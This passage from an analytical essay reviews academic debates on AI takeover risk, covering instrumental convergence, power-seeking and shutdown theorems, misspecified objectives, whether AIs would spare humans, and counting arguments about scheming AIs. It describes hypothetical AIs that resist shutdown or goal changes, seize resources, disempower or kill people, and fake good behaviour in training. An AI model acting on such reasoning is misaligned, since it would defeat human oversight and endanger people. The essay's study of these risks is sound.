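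The third step is more worrying, because people could die as a side effect. Suppose an AI covered the Earth with computers to calculate digits of pi, and the computers gave off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The heat that an object radiates grows with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the planet's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19 per cent for it to radiate twice as much. The average surface temperature would rise from about 15 to about 70 degrees Celsius, even if the atmosphere trapped no more heat than it does now. People can't live at 70 degrees, though engineers can build computers that run at that temperature.

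An AI could also take control from people without killing them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes three ways in which an AI's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. People might permanently lose control of their future (disempowerment). The AI might use its power to achieve a final goal that is itself disastrous for people. Or it might kill or enslave people to stop them from threatening it later. Disempowered people could still be alive, so their world might count as a future with humans even though they wouldn't govern themselves.

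### Means to almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that an agent with nearly any final goal has reason to survive, keep that goal from changing, improve its own thinking, develop technology and acquire resources.

An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't make any more afterwards. It should also resist having its goal changed to making as few as possible, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips, which is worse by its present goal. Even an AI that only wants to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent computers, as Bales and colleagues point out.

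Later writers often group these means as forms of power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that capable AIs with objectives that people don't share could become adversaries of the people who want to stop them.

The thesis has exceptions. Money is little help to an AI whose only goal is to do nothing. Bales and colleagues also report the legal scholar Peter Salib's argument that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control its successor's goals.

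Bostrom accepts that people might be able to make helping them the AI's best way to pursue an unrelated goal. For example, an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi might work honestly for a company in exchange for computer time. But he writes that if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". An AI's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of what it would do once it became powerful.

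### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

An AI's goal might also cover only some of the things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose goal includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person always prefers more of each feature, and the robot always prefers more of each feature in its goal.

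All the features share the same limited resources. A state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises whenever any feature increases. Each feature also has a minimum value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal is at its minimum. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on a feature in its goal. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

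Their main example is a system that recommends content to a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and a budget limits the sum of their squares to 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because wellbeing is extremely hard to measure.

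Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and wellbeing start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. Their squares add up to 100.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and wellbeing | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 16 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 20 |
| End | About 7.1 each | 0 each | About 14.1 |

The designers would be pleased at first, since the total rises by a quarter. But the system keeps going past the best point because its own score is still rising, and it eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

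The loss can also be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under certain conditions, the robot will eventually push the person's wellbeing below any given level, provided that a feature omitted from its goal can fall far enough. The main condition is roughly that a world changed too much in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when further increases in each feature bring less and less benefit for the resources they use. If it holds, neither choosing different features for the robot's goal nor changing the method of optimising helps as long as a feature is missing.

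If the number of people alive is one of the omitted features, its minimum is zero. But the result depends on every feature competing with every other for resources. In reality, some things people care about support each other. For example, a mining company that wants only gold still has reason to keep its miners healthy. An AI might have a similar reason to look after people while it needed their work, but it would lose that reason once machines could do it better.

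One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to have the robot keep constant all the features its score leaves out. The robot then does no hidden damage, so any rise in its score is a real gain for the person. This is difficult because there may be very many omitted features, and nobody has a full list.

The other remedy is for the person to watch the robot and keep revising its goal. In the worst case, the robot might destroy an enormous amount of something its goal omits for a tiny gain, and the only safe response would be to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can benefit by repeatedly resetting its goal to the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. With both remedies, the person eventually gets the best possible state.

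The revisions can work only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and lets the person change its goal. If Bostrom is right that most agents have reason to keep their goals, a powerful AI might resist such a change. Economists study a milder version of this difficulty as the principal–agent problem, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also makes the comparison. An employer who sets a worker's incentives cannot see everything the worker does, but can usually change the contract or dismiss the worker.

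### Do most goals favour staying switched on?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the theorem that Thorstad criticised with his Dreamland example. In a simple illustration of the idea, an agent can end up in any one of four states, one of which is shutdown. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the agent goes to the state with the highest reward and stays there. All four states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so three quarters of possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. If there were a million states, all but one in a million reward functions would favour avoiding it.

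The theorem doesn't require random rewards. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them, and staying switched on is better in the other 18. The same is true of any four different rewards.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3.

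The result about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent behaves optimally.
- It cares about its average reward over the long run. If it cared only about its next step, having more options later wouldn't matter to it.
- Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.
- Each way of shuffling the rewards counts equally.

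Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks don't meet these conditions, that trained systems rarely behave optimally, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They say they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power.

The theorem applies to any single state, not just shutdown. For example, most reward functions also favour ending up somewhere other than the centre of a particular room. The move that gives an agent more power also isn't always the better one. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, that move is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

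Staying switched on also doesn't imply removing people. In the four-state example, people might be alive in all three other states or in none. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the long run would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

Keeping options open could give an AI a reason to spare people. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot in a room with a vase would tend not to break it straight away, because breaking it reduces the robot's later options. Human extinction, like breaking the vase, would be very hard to reverse. But an AI with only this reason to spare people could keep a small number of them, or perhaps just their genomes.

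### Would an AI pursue everything that would help it?

Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence tend to run together three claims, each much stronger than the one before.

1. Power would increase the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

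He illustrates the gaps with money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want to be paid for their work, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody wants to rule the world. Evidence for the first claim therefore isn't enough to establish the third.

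An informal argument for the third claim is that people will probably build misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals are undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to be far too indifferent to disempowering people, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. Thorstad calls the second possibility "rapid swamping".

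He doubts that developers will make mistakes this serious, partly because language models already understand a lot about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan, but an AI's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do with real power.

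Thorstad also argues that the theorem about shutdown suggests only that an AI might resist being switched off if it already had a goal that threatened humanity, and doesn't show that an AI would have such a goal. An AI that wanted to benefit people, or save the whales, would also have reason to stay switched on.

His last objection is that we can't learn how likely an AI is to have dangerous goals by counting the ways its rewards could be shuffled. Suppose a man assigns a value of 1 to helping an old woman cross the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

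This is a convincing objection to the counting, but it is mostly about whether an AI would have a dangerous goal. It is less reassuring about what an AI with such a goal would do. Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing the bank, but an AI that gave no weight to people wouldn't have any, so only the drawbacks and risks would hold it back.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, discussing how strongly an AI would want power, note that nation states seek power without obliterating every competitor. They suggest that states may hold back because they place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere. Whether a little such concern would be enough for an AI to leave humans in the future is a separate question from what an AI with none would do.

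### What would an AI with random desires do?

Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI could decide not to seek power for the same reasons.

To test Bostrom's thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He represents her desires by assigning a number to every complete way the world could go, with higher numbers for the worlds she would like more. He assumes the numbers are random and independent, with the same average for every world and an equal chance of falling any given distance above or below it. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected value.

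If Sia has just two options and faces a single decision, she is equally likely to prefer either of them, whatever they are. Faced with a choice between continuing to calculate pi and stopping to take over the world, she would have even odds of doing each. With n options, the chance that she chooses any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25 per cent for three options and 12.5 per cent for four. (These results assume that she can care about every difference between the options, including the act of choosing itself.)

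Gallow does find that Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later.

The tendency to leave less to chance has a simple mathematical source. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected value is a weighted average of random numbers. Gallow shows that our uncertainty about that average is proportional to

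√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

This equals 1 if the act is certain to lead to one world, and 1/2 if it is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds. An average of several random numbers tends to be less extreme than a single random number. So when there are three or more options and the numbers follow a normal distribution, an act with a certain result is more likely to come out best, and also more likely to come out worst.

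Gallow argues that this isn't the same as a tendency to seek power. Sia might leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she can't foresee what she would choose afterwards. Staying alive might also leave more to chance than dying, if she is likely to disrupt the world in new ways.

The tendency to prefer more choices later is closest to Turner's result. In the four-state example, staying switched on lets the agent choose among three states, any of which could be the best one. But Gallow points out that disempowering people might leave Sia with fewer options, because there would be fewer agents to interact with.

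Bales and colleagues reply that these results depend on Sia's desires being random, whereas the goals of real AIs won't be random. In an online discussion of Gallow's paper, a reader also objected that more control over the future is very valuable for most random goals, so most agents would gather power early and use it later. Gallow answered that he wasn't at all confident about what randomly chosen desires would favour in such a case.

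The reply from Bales and colleagues seems right, and an AI with a real goal would probably act differently from Sia. Sia's desires about each complete world are independent, so she is as likely to care about which button she presses as about what it does. An AI that wants paperclips is indifferent between two worlds with the same number of them, so it judges its actions only by their results. This makes resources more useful to it than to Sia. Gallow therefore gives a good objection to predicting disaster just because we don't know what an AI will want, but says much less about an AI with a definite and ambitious goal.

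Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" nearly any goal. In Sharadin's example, putting up an umbrella full of holes doesn't benefit someone who wants to stay dry. He considers two accounts of promotion, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that both undermine the premise. He concludes that we needn't be scared on account of instrumental convergence.

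But an AI that picks the plan with the highest expected value doesn't need a theory of promotion. If taking over a power station would give it more digits of pi on average, it will do so whether or not philosophers would say it had a reason to.

Sharadin also observes that philosophers have usually drawn more hopeful conclusions from this kind of reasoning. According to one common reading of Immanuel Kant, agents with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have reason to want a world where people help each other. This argument is less comforting when applied to a superintelligence, which might never need anyone's help.

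Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He models an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events to a final outcome, and makes almost no assumptions about what the agent wants. He concludes that power helps with a wide range of goals, but that we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants.

For example, suppose one path lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another lets it choose between C and D. Either path could be better, depending on the agent's goal. But a path that lets it choose from all four is at least as good as either, whatever it wants. An agent with absolute power would be in a similar position, because it could bring about whichever outcome it liked best. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power,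 such as a superintelligence with no serious rivals. But he doesn't endorse the whole argument for catastrophe, because he thinks it is unclear how hard it will be to train dangerous tendencies out of AIs.

### Goals that need only so much

Gallow gives the example of an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or extra resources, and acquiring them would only delay the delivery. By contrast, an AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible would always benefit from another computer.

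A simple model shows how much this difference matters. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources, which it can safely keep if it cooperates with people. If it tries to take over the world, it gets a billion units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Having nothing is worth 0 to it. It should attempt the takeover if

p × (value of a billion units) > value of one unit

where p is the chance of success.

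| How the AI values r units of resources | Value of one unit | Value of a billion units | Chance of success that makes a takeover worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount: r | 1 | 1,000,000,000 | More than one in a billion |
| With diminishing returns: √r | 1 | About 31,600 | More than about 1 in 31,600 |
| With an upper limit: r/(r + 1) | 0.5 | Almost 1 | More than about 50 per cent |
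| Fully satisfied by one unit | 1 | 1 | None |

An AI of the first kind would gamble on almost any opportunity, but a fully satisfied AI would never have a reason to. The theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also don't apply to a fully satisfied AI, because they assume that the robot always has more to gain.

The satisfied AI is less safe if people threaten what it has. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that they will take its one unit away, cooperation gives it a 99.9 per cent chance of getting what it wants, and it would do better to attempt a takeover that was more likely than that to succeed. Human armies and rival AIs might keep the chance of a successful takeover below 99.9 per cent for a long time, but a superintelligence that could overpower everyone might exceed it. Extra resources would also help an AI make sure that it had what it wanted. For example, an AI that only wanted one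 quart of milk on the doorstep might build more and more sensors to check that the milk was there.

How long the goal lasts also matters. An AI that wants to deliver some milk by noon has no reason to conquer the world if that would take past noon, and after noon it has nothing left to protect. An AI that wants to keep a particular stone intact forever needs hardly any resources at first, but it has reason to guard against everything that might ever damage the stone, including people.

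Finally, a single goal that is hard to satisfy can keep an AI wanting more resources, even if its other goals are easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI cares a great deal about delivering the milk and very slightly about the number of paperclips. Once it has delivered the milk, the only way left to improve things by its own standards is to make paperclips. If the value it places on them never levels off, the paperclips it could make with a billion units of resources could matter more to it than the milk did, even though it barely cares about each one.

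## Would a little concern for humans be enough?

An AI that gave no weight to people and could always use more resources would have little reason to leave them the Earth. But keeping people alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a very weak wish to do so might be enough. If AIs are likely to have that wish, futures with humans are a much wider target than they first appear.

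### The price of some sunlight

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches the Earth it has spread over a sphere whose radius d is the distance between the two, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. The Earth intercepts as much of this light as a flat disk with the Earth's own radius R, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Its share of the total is the area of the disk divided by the area of the sphere:

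πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than one part in two billion of its energy. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI progress conclude that superintelligences will leave us alone because the Solar System is so big.

Yudkowsky (2024) replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that being able to spare something easily isn't a reason to give it away. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with about $170 billion. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of Arnault's fortune, but Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He could if he wanted to, but so could people with far less money. He is also very unlikely to do it by chance, because his fortune would cover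 only about two billion payments of $77, and he could spend $77 on far more than two billion things.

Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and the Earth, since it would have reason to collect any energy worth more than the effort of collecting it.

Both replies are convincing about an AI with no concern for people, which is the only case they are meant to cover. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need to leave a gap. Yudkowsky points out that the bodies of everyone alive today run on only about 800 gigawatts, roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Even if growing the food wasted 99.9 per cent of the energy, feeding everyone would take far less than the sunlight that now falls on the Earth. So human survival depends much less on how much energy it requires than on whether an AI would want to provide it.

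### Where slight concern might come from

Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on giving AIs the goals their makers intend, thinks there is a good chance a little concern for humans would be enough. In a comment on Soares's post, he guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources, he says, is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend much more than that on causes such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

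Elsewhere in the same debate, Christiano says the trait that matters is kindness, which he defines as caring at least slightly about what existing weaker beings want. He estimates that humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on it. Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, but he thinks their example makes it hard to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. Evolution made no deliberate effort to produce kindness, whereas developers train AIs on human writing and reward them for treating people well. An AI with many messy preferences would also have many chances to end up with this one, and satisfying it would take so few resources that the AI wouldn't be at much of a disadvantage.

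Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents that AI training won't repeat, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their habit of living near their allies. Christiano replies that if many separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have had some helpful accidents too. His argument is a good reason not to put the chance of kindness near zero, but we can't use it to estimate how high that chance is.

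Soares doubts that a little concern would be enough, but for a different reason. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects a superintelligence to look for whatever best satisfies that preference, which probably wouldn't be existing people. An AI that enjoyed human conversation, for example, might prefer talking to puppets it had designed to be better at conversation. Soares compares this to people who set out to preserve the natural environment. Given enough power, they might change it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and end up with something very different from what they had wanted to preserve.

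Soares also thinks there are many ways to care about what people want, most of which would turn out badly. An AI might grant people's wishes even if the wishes ruined them, or satisfy a baby's wishes without ever letting it grow up. He accepts that a superintelligence could work out what people would want on reflection, but doubts that its particular way of caring would lead it to give them that. Christiano answers that anyone trying to help can see when the people they are helping hate the result, and can then try something else. He seems right about survival, because almost any way of caring about what people want would give an AI a reason not to kill them. Soares's objection is stronger against the hope that slight concern would give people a future they would choose after careful thought. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but distort them,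 rather than kill them.

### A share or an amount?

An AI could care slightly about people in two ways. It might set aside a fixed share of its resources for them, as a family might give 1 per cent of its income to charity. If that share were enough to keep people alive, they would survive no matter how much the AI acquired. Or it might value human survival as much as a fixed amount of resources, such as a thousand stars, and spare people only if doing so meant giving up less than that.

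The second kind of concern is much less safe, because even a tiny share of what the AI could reach can be enormous. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that the main drawback of keeping people alive would be a delay to the AI's industrial expansion, probably of less than a month and very likely of less than a year. If each year of waiting puts about three galaxies out of reach, as Ord's figures imply, a month's delay would put a quarter of a galaxy out of reach. That is one part in 60 billion of what the AI could reach, but it contains something like 25 billion stars.

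A reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. If it killed everyone, it would lose about eight billion points, as many as it would gain from eight million stars. The reader thought this AI might slow its expansion to keep people alive, but if a year's delay means losing three galaxies of 100 billion stars each, it would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes.

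In reply to a similar objection, Greenblatt said he meant the first kind of concern. He thinks it is fairly natural, since even people who mostly care about maximising overall welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. This is a reasonable claim about people, but an AI trained to get the highest possible score might not share their reluctance. The fact that keeping humans alive would take few resources is therefore reassuring only if AIs give some weight to what they would be doing to people who already exist, and don't just compare final results.

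### Before and after a takeover

An AI could keep humans alive with little sacrifice only once it was securely in control. During a takeover, sparing people could reduce its chance of winning. Suppose killing most people would raise this chance from 95 to 96 per cent. By sparing them, the AI would give up 1 per cent of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Very slight concern for humans wouldn't be enough to stop it from killing them.

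This danger should shrink as the AI's advantage grows. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make people harmless using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares argues that people would still be a threat because they could build a second superintelligence, and that killing them would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using modest resources compared with those needed to feed that person. If so, people would be in most danger from an AI that could defeat them but couldn't be sure of doing so. Even this AI might want to keep some people alive as allies.

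Rivalry between AIs could also put an AI that spared people at a serious disadvantage. If all the AIs waited a month to spare people, they would lose almost nothing. But if two AIs were at war and each could double its industry every month, one that paused for a month would end up with half as much industry as its enemy. Christiano thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

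Greenblatt gives two more reasons why slight concern might not be enough. An impatient AI might care much more about a month's delay than about losing a few distant galaxies. An AI might also never get round to protecting people, as large organisations tend to neglect very small priorities unrelated to their main work.

His overall estimates assume that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power.

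| Cause | Chance of human extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | 25 per cent chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs want to kill people or change them drastically | 4 per cent | 8 per cent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5 per cent | About 25 per cent of people die on average |
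| All causes | About 25 per cent | About 50 per cent of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into a very different person without their informed consent. He doesn't count copying a person into software as death if the person would accept this on reflection.

To get the first row, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That gives people a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of escaping mass death from industrial expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the AIs might care more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

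The 85 per cent matters most, and people disagree widely about it. The reader who imagined the AI with points put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 12 lowers the chance of escaping from 68 per cent to about 10. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over, and he later lowered this to perhaps 20 per cent.

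Responding to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin objects that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die merely as a side effect of industry. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the three causes are as separate as they appear in the table, because an AI whose factories were making the Earth uninhabitable would probably also be at war with humans.

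### Trade, storage and caution

An AI might also spare people because it expected something in return. Greenblatt guessed that 40 per cent of his optimism depended on AIs being slightly kind and 60 per cent on trade, mostly with third parties such as aliens who wanted humans to survive. A simpler possibility is that AIs would trade directly with people.

Katja Grace thinks it is misleading to argue, as people often do, that AIs wouldn't trade with us just as we don't trade with ants. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, driving pests away from crops, or looking for leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria every day for about $5 worth of food. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them for it. AIs could communicate with us, so they wouldn't face this obstacle.

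One reader replied that trade also requires that nothing else can do the work more cheaply. People would eventually stop meeting this condition if an AI could design a machine that uses fewer resources to do anything a person does. Economists might answer with comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. On their own, the more productive country needs 26 hours of work and the other needs 50. If the first makes all the buns and exchanges half of them for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours.

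But this calculation assumes that both countries will go on existing and keep their land. Comparative advantage didn't protect horses once cars could do their work, because many horses were no longer worth the price of their hay. Similarly, an AI would gain by trading with people only if their work was worth more to it than what it could make from the energy, land and materials they use. That could well be true while it had few robots and needed people to run mines and power stations. So trade would protect people best early on, when slight concern would protect them least, but probably not for long.

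Trade with aliens could last longer, since an AI might keep people in case it later met someone who would trade for them. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth. But an AI that cared only about a possible sale could store everyone's mind without running it, which for those people would be much the same as death. A reader of his notes adds that the aliens would need to care about humans in particular, since aliens who just wanted more happy beings could create a trillion of their own.

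An AI might also spare people out of caution. It might suspect that it was in a simulation whose creators would reward it for treating a defeated species well. If sparing people took a billionth of its resources, a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth more than a thousandth of its resources would be enough to justify it. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their own future might run such simulations to influence untested AIs.

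A different observer might reward the AI for something else, such as efficiency, which weakens this argument. Greenblatt also warns that those who could offer resources in exchange for our survival may have better uses for them, and that an AI may not care about such bargains. Caution still gives an AI some reason to avoid irreversible actions, but nobody knows how strong that reason would be.

### Alive but not in charge

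In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that if developers stay on their present course and soon build AIs that can advance technology without human help, people will probably survive but permanently lose control of their future. They might live very well on the resources AIs allowed them, but those would be a tiny part of what humanity could have had.

Nesov observes that people mistreat farm animals because they get something out of them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would have no similar reason to mistreat them. If it were also far too powerful for humans to threaten, it could keep them alive and comfortable safely and with few resources. Slight concern for humans would then be enough, and it might get that from training on human writing. Similarly, he thinks most people would probably save a civilisation of intelligent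 octopuses from dying out if doing so were safe and took almost no resources. He thinks the risk of extinction comes mainly from the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, also finds that the expected degree of AI control over the world is far higher than the odds of human extinction. He estimated starting probabilities from sets of events that might be comparable to an AI takeover or to extinction caused by AI. He calls the exercise rough and says it required many subjective judgements, so it supports Nesov's conclusion only weakly.

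One reader objected that Nesov's outcome depends on a fragile balance, because people would die out if AIs cared slightly less and would get a real share of power if AIs cared slightly more. The balance may not be so fragile if keeping people alive takes as few resources as Greenblatt thinks. An AI that gave people a billionth of its resources could keep them alive, and one that gave them 1 per cent, ten million times as much, would still hold nearly all the power. People would be alive but disempowered under both.

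Even a trillionth would be a lot by present standards. Nesov estimates that humanity could settle about four billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars, far more than the thousand the Icelandic-speaking shepherds would need. But an AI with slight concern might not give people any of these. A commenter on Soares's post suggests that AIs might learn to respect the boundaries of existing beings without wanting to create more beings. Such an AI would leave the farms in Iceland alone but have no reason to build others around distant stars.

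Disempowered people might elect councils and settle local disputes, but AIs could overrule them at any time. Their world would be a future with humans only in the sense that biological humans were alive in it. Nesov defines the future of humanity more loosely, to include all minds that develop from present civilisation, even if none of them are biological humans. He accepts that a stingy AI might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives. His definition would count this as the future of humanity surviving.

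This helps explain why people who roughly agree about what might happen disagree about how much it matters. Soares cares mainly about what humanity could do with the rest of the universe, so he doesn't think it matters much whether a few people live on in something like a zoo. A commenter on his post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. If the real chance of that is 50 per cent, telling them it is nearly certain would mislead them about what they care about most. Greenblatt also finds it implausible that death is nearly certain, but he doubts a moderate change in the estimate should alter what people do now, since losing control permanently would be very bad anyway.

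Nesov argues that the prospect of disempowerment is a reason to wait before building superintelligence. By Ord's figures, even a thousand-year delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies, while permanent disempowerment would deprive humanity of almost all of them. Nesov says the main argument left for hurrying is that advanced AI might give people alive today better health and much longer lives.

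## Does the number of possible bad goals tell us what training will produce?

A superintelligence's goals would largely determine whether people survive and how well they live. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it directly. The AI is a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers, and a method called gradient descent repeatedly nudges those numbers in whatever direction improves the network's score. Developers can see how the AI behaves in training, but many different goals could lead to the same good behaviour.

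According to a counting argument about goals, very few of the goals that fit the training data would favour people in every situation the AI might later face, so training will probably produce one that doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same argument on their book's website, where they write that an AI may steer towards something its developers never intended because there are many ways to perform well in training.

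Suppose 1,000 goals fit the data and only one favours people. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of getting the good one is 0.1 per cent. If training is 10,000 times as likely to produce the good one as any particular bad one, the chance is 10,000/10,999, or about 91 per cent, even though the number of bad goals is the same. Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to creationist arguments that proteins can't have evolved, which leave out natural selection.

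### A strict argument and a hazy one

The best-known version of the argument is about schemers, AIs that behave well in training because they expect this to bring them power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith illustrates it with an AI that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. To score well without scheming, the AI has to want coins, something that nearly always goes with coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything, as long as its goal is long-term and more power would help achieve it. AIs that wanted as many paperclips, staples or happy beings as possible would all collect coins in training so that they could pursue their real goals afterwards. In this sense, there are many more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.

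The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, moves directly from there to the conclusion that training will probably produce a schemer. It gives equal weight to every individual AI that scores well. Carlsmith doesn't accept this step, because training may favour one class of AIs over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants of each kind is a poor guide to where he ate last night.

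Carlsmith also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large numerical advantage. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

But those steps help only if they distinguish schemers from other AIs. A schemer that behaves perfectly in training earns the same score as an honest AI, so gradient descent has no obvious way to remove it. Carlsmith's main hope is that scheming takes extra work. The AI has to reason from its real goal to the behaviour its developers want, and keep looking for chances to escape without falling for fake ones. If an honest AI could spend that effort on the task, it would score slightly better.

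Carlsmith does find the hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for an AI to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good account of why training would avoid them all. The number of goals still matters in this argument. Carlsmith gives little weight to the possibility that an AI would behave well in order to win pay rises for the staff who built it, because that requires one very particular goal. He admits that the argument is unprincipled and informal.

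Both versions assume that scheming would work. But Carlsmith, crediting Katja Grace, notes that once an AI is scheming, the content of its goal no longer affects what it does in training. A schemer that wants paperclips acts just like one that wants staples, so further training could turn the first into the second without changing its score. An AI that expected this would have less reason to scheme. Carlsmith compares the AI to a person who stacks bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity. If a machine constantly adjusted their brain to make them stack better, they might end up caring mostly about bricks.

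### Why don't neural networks memorise everything?

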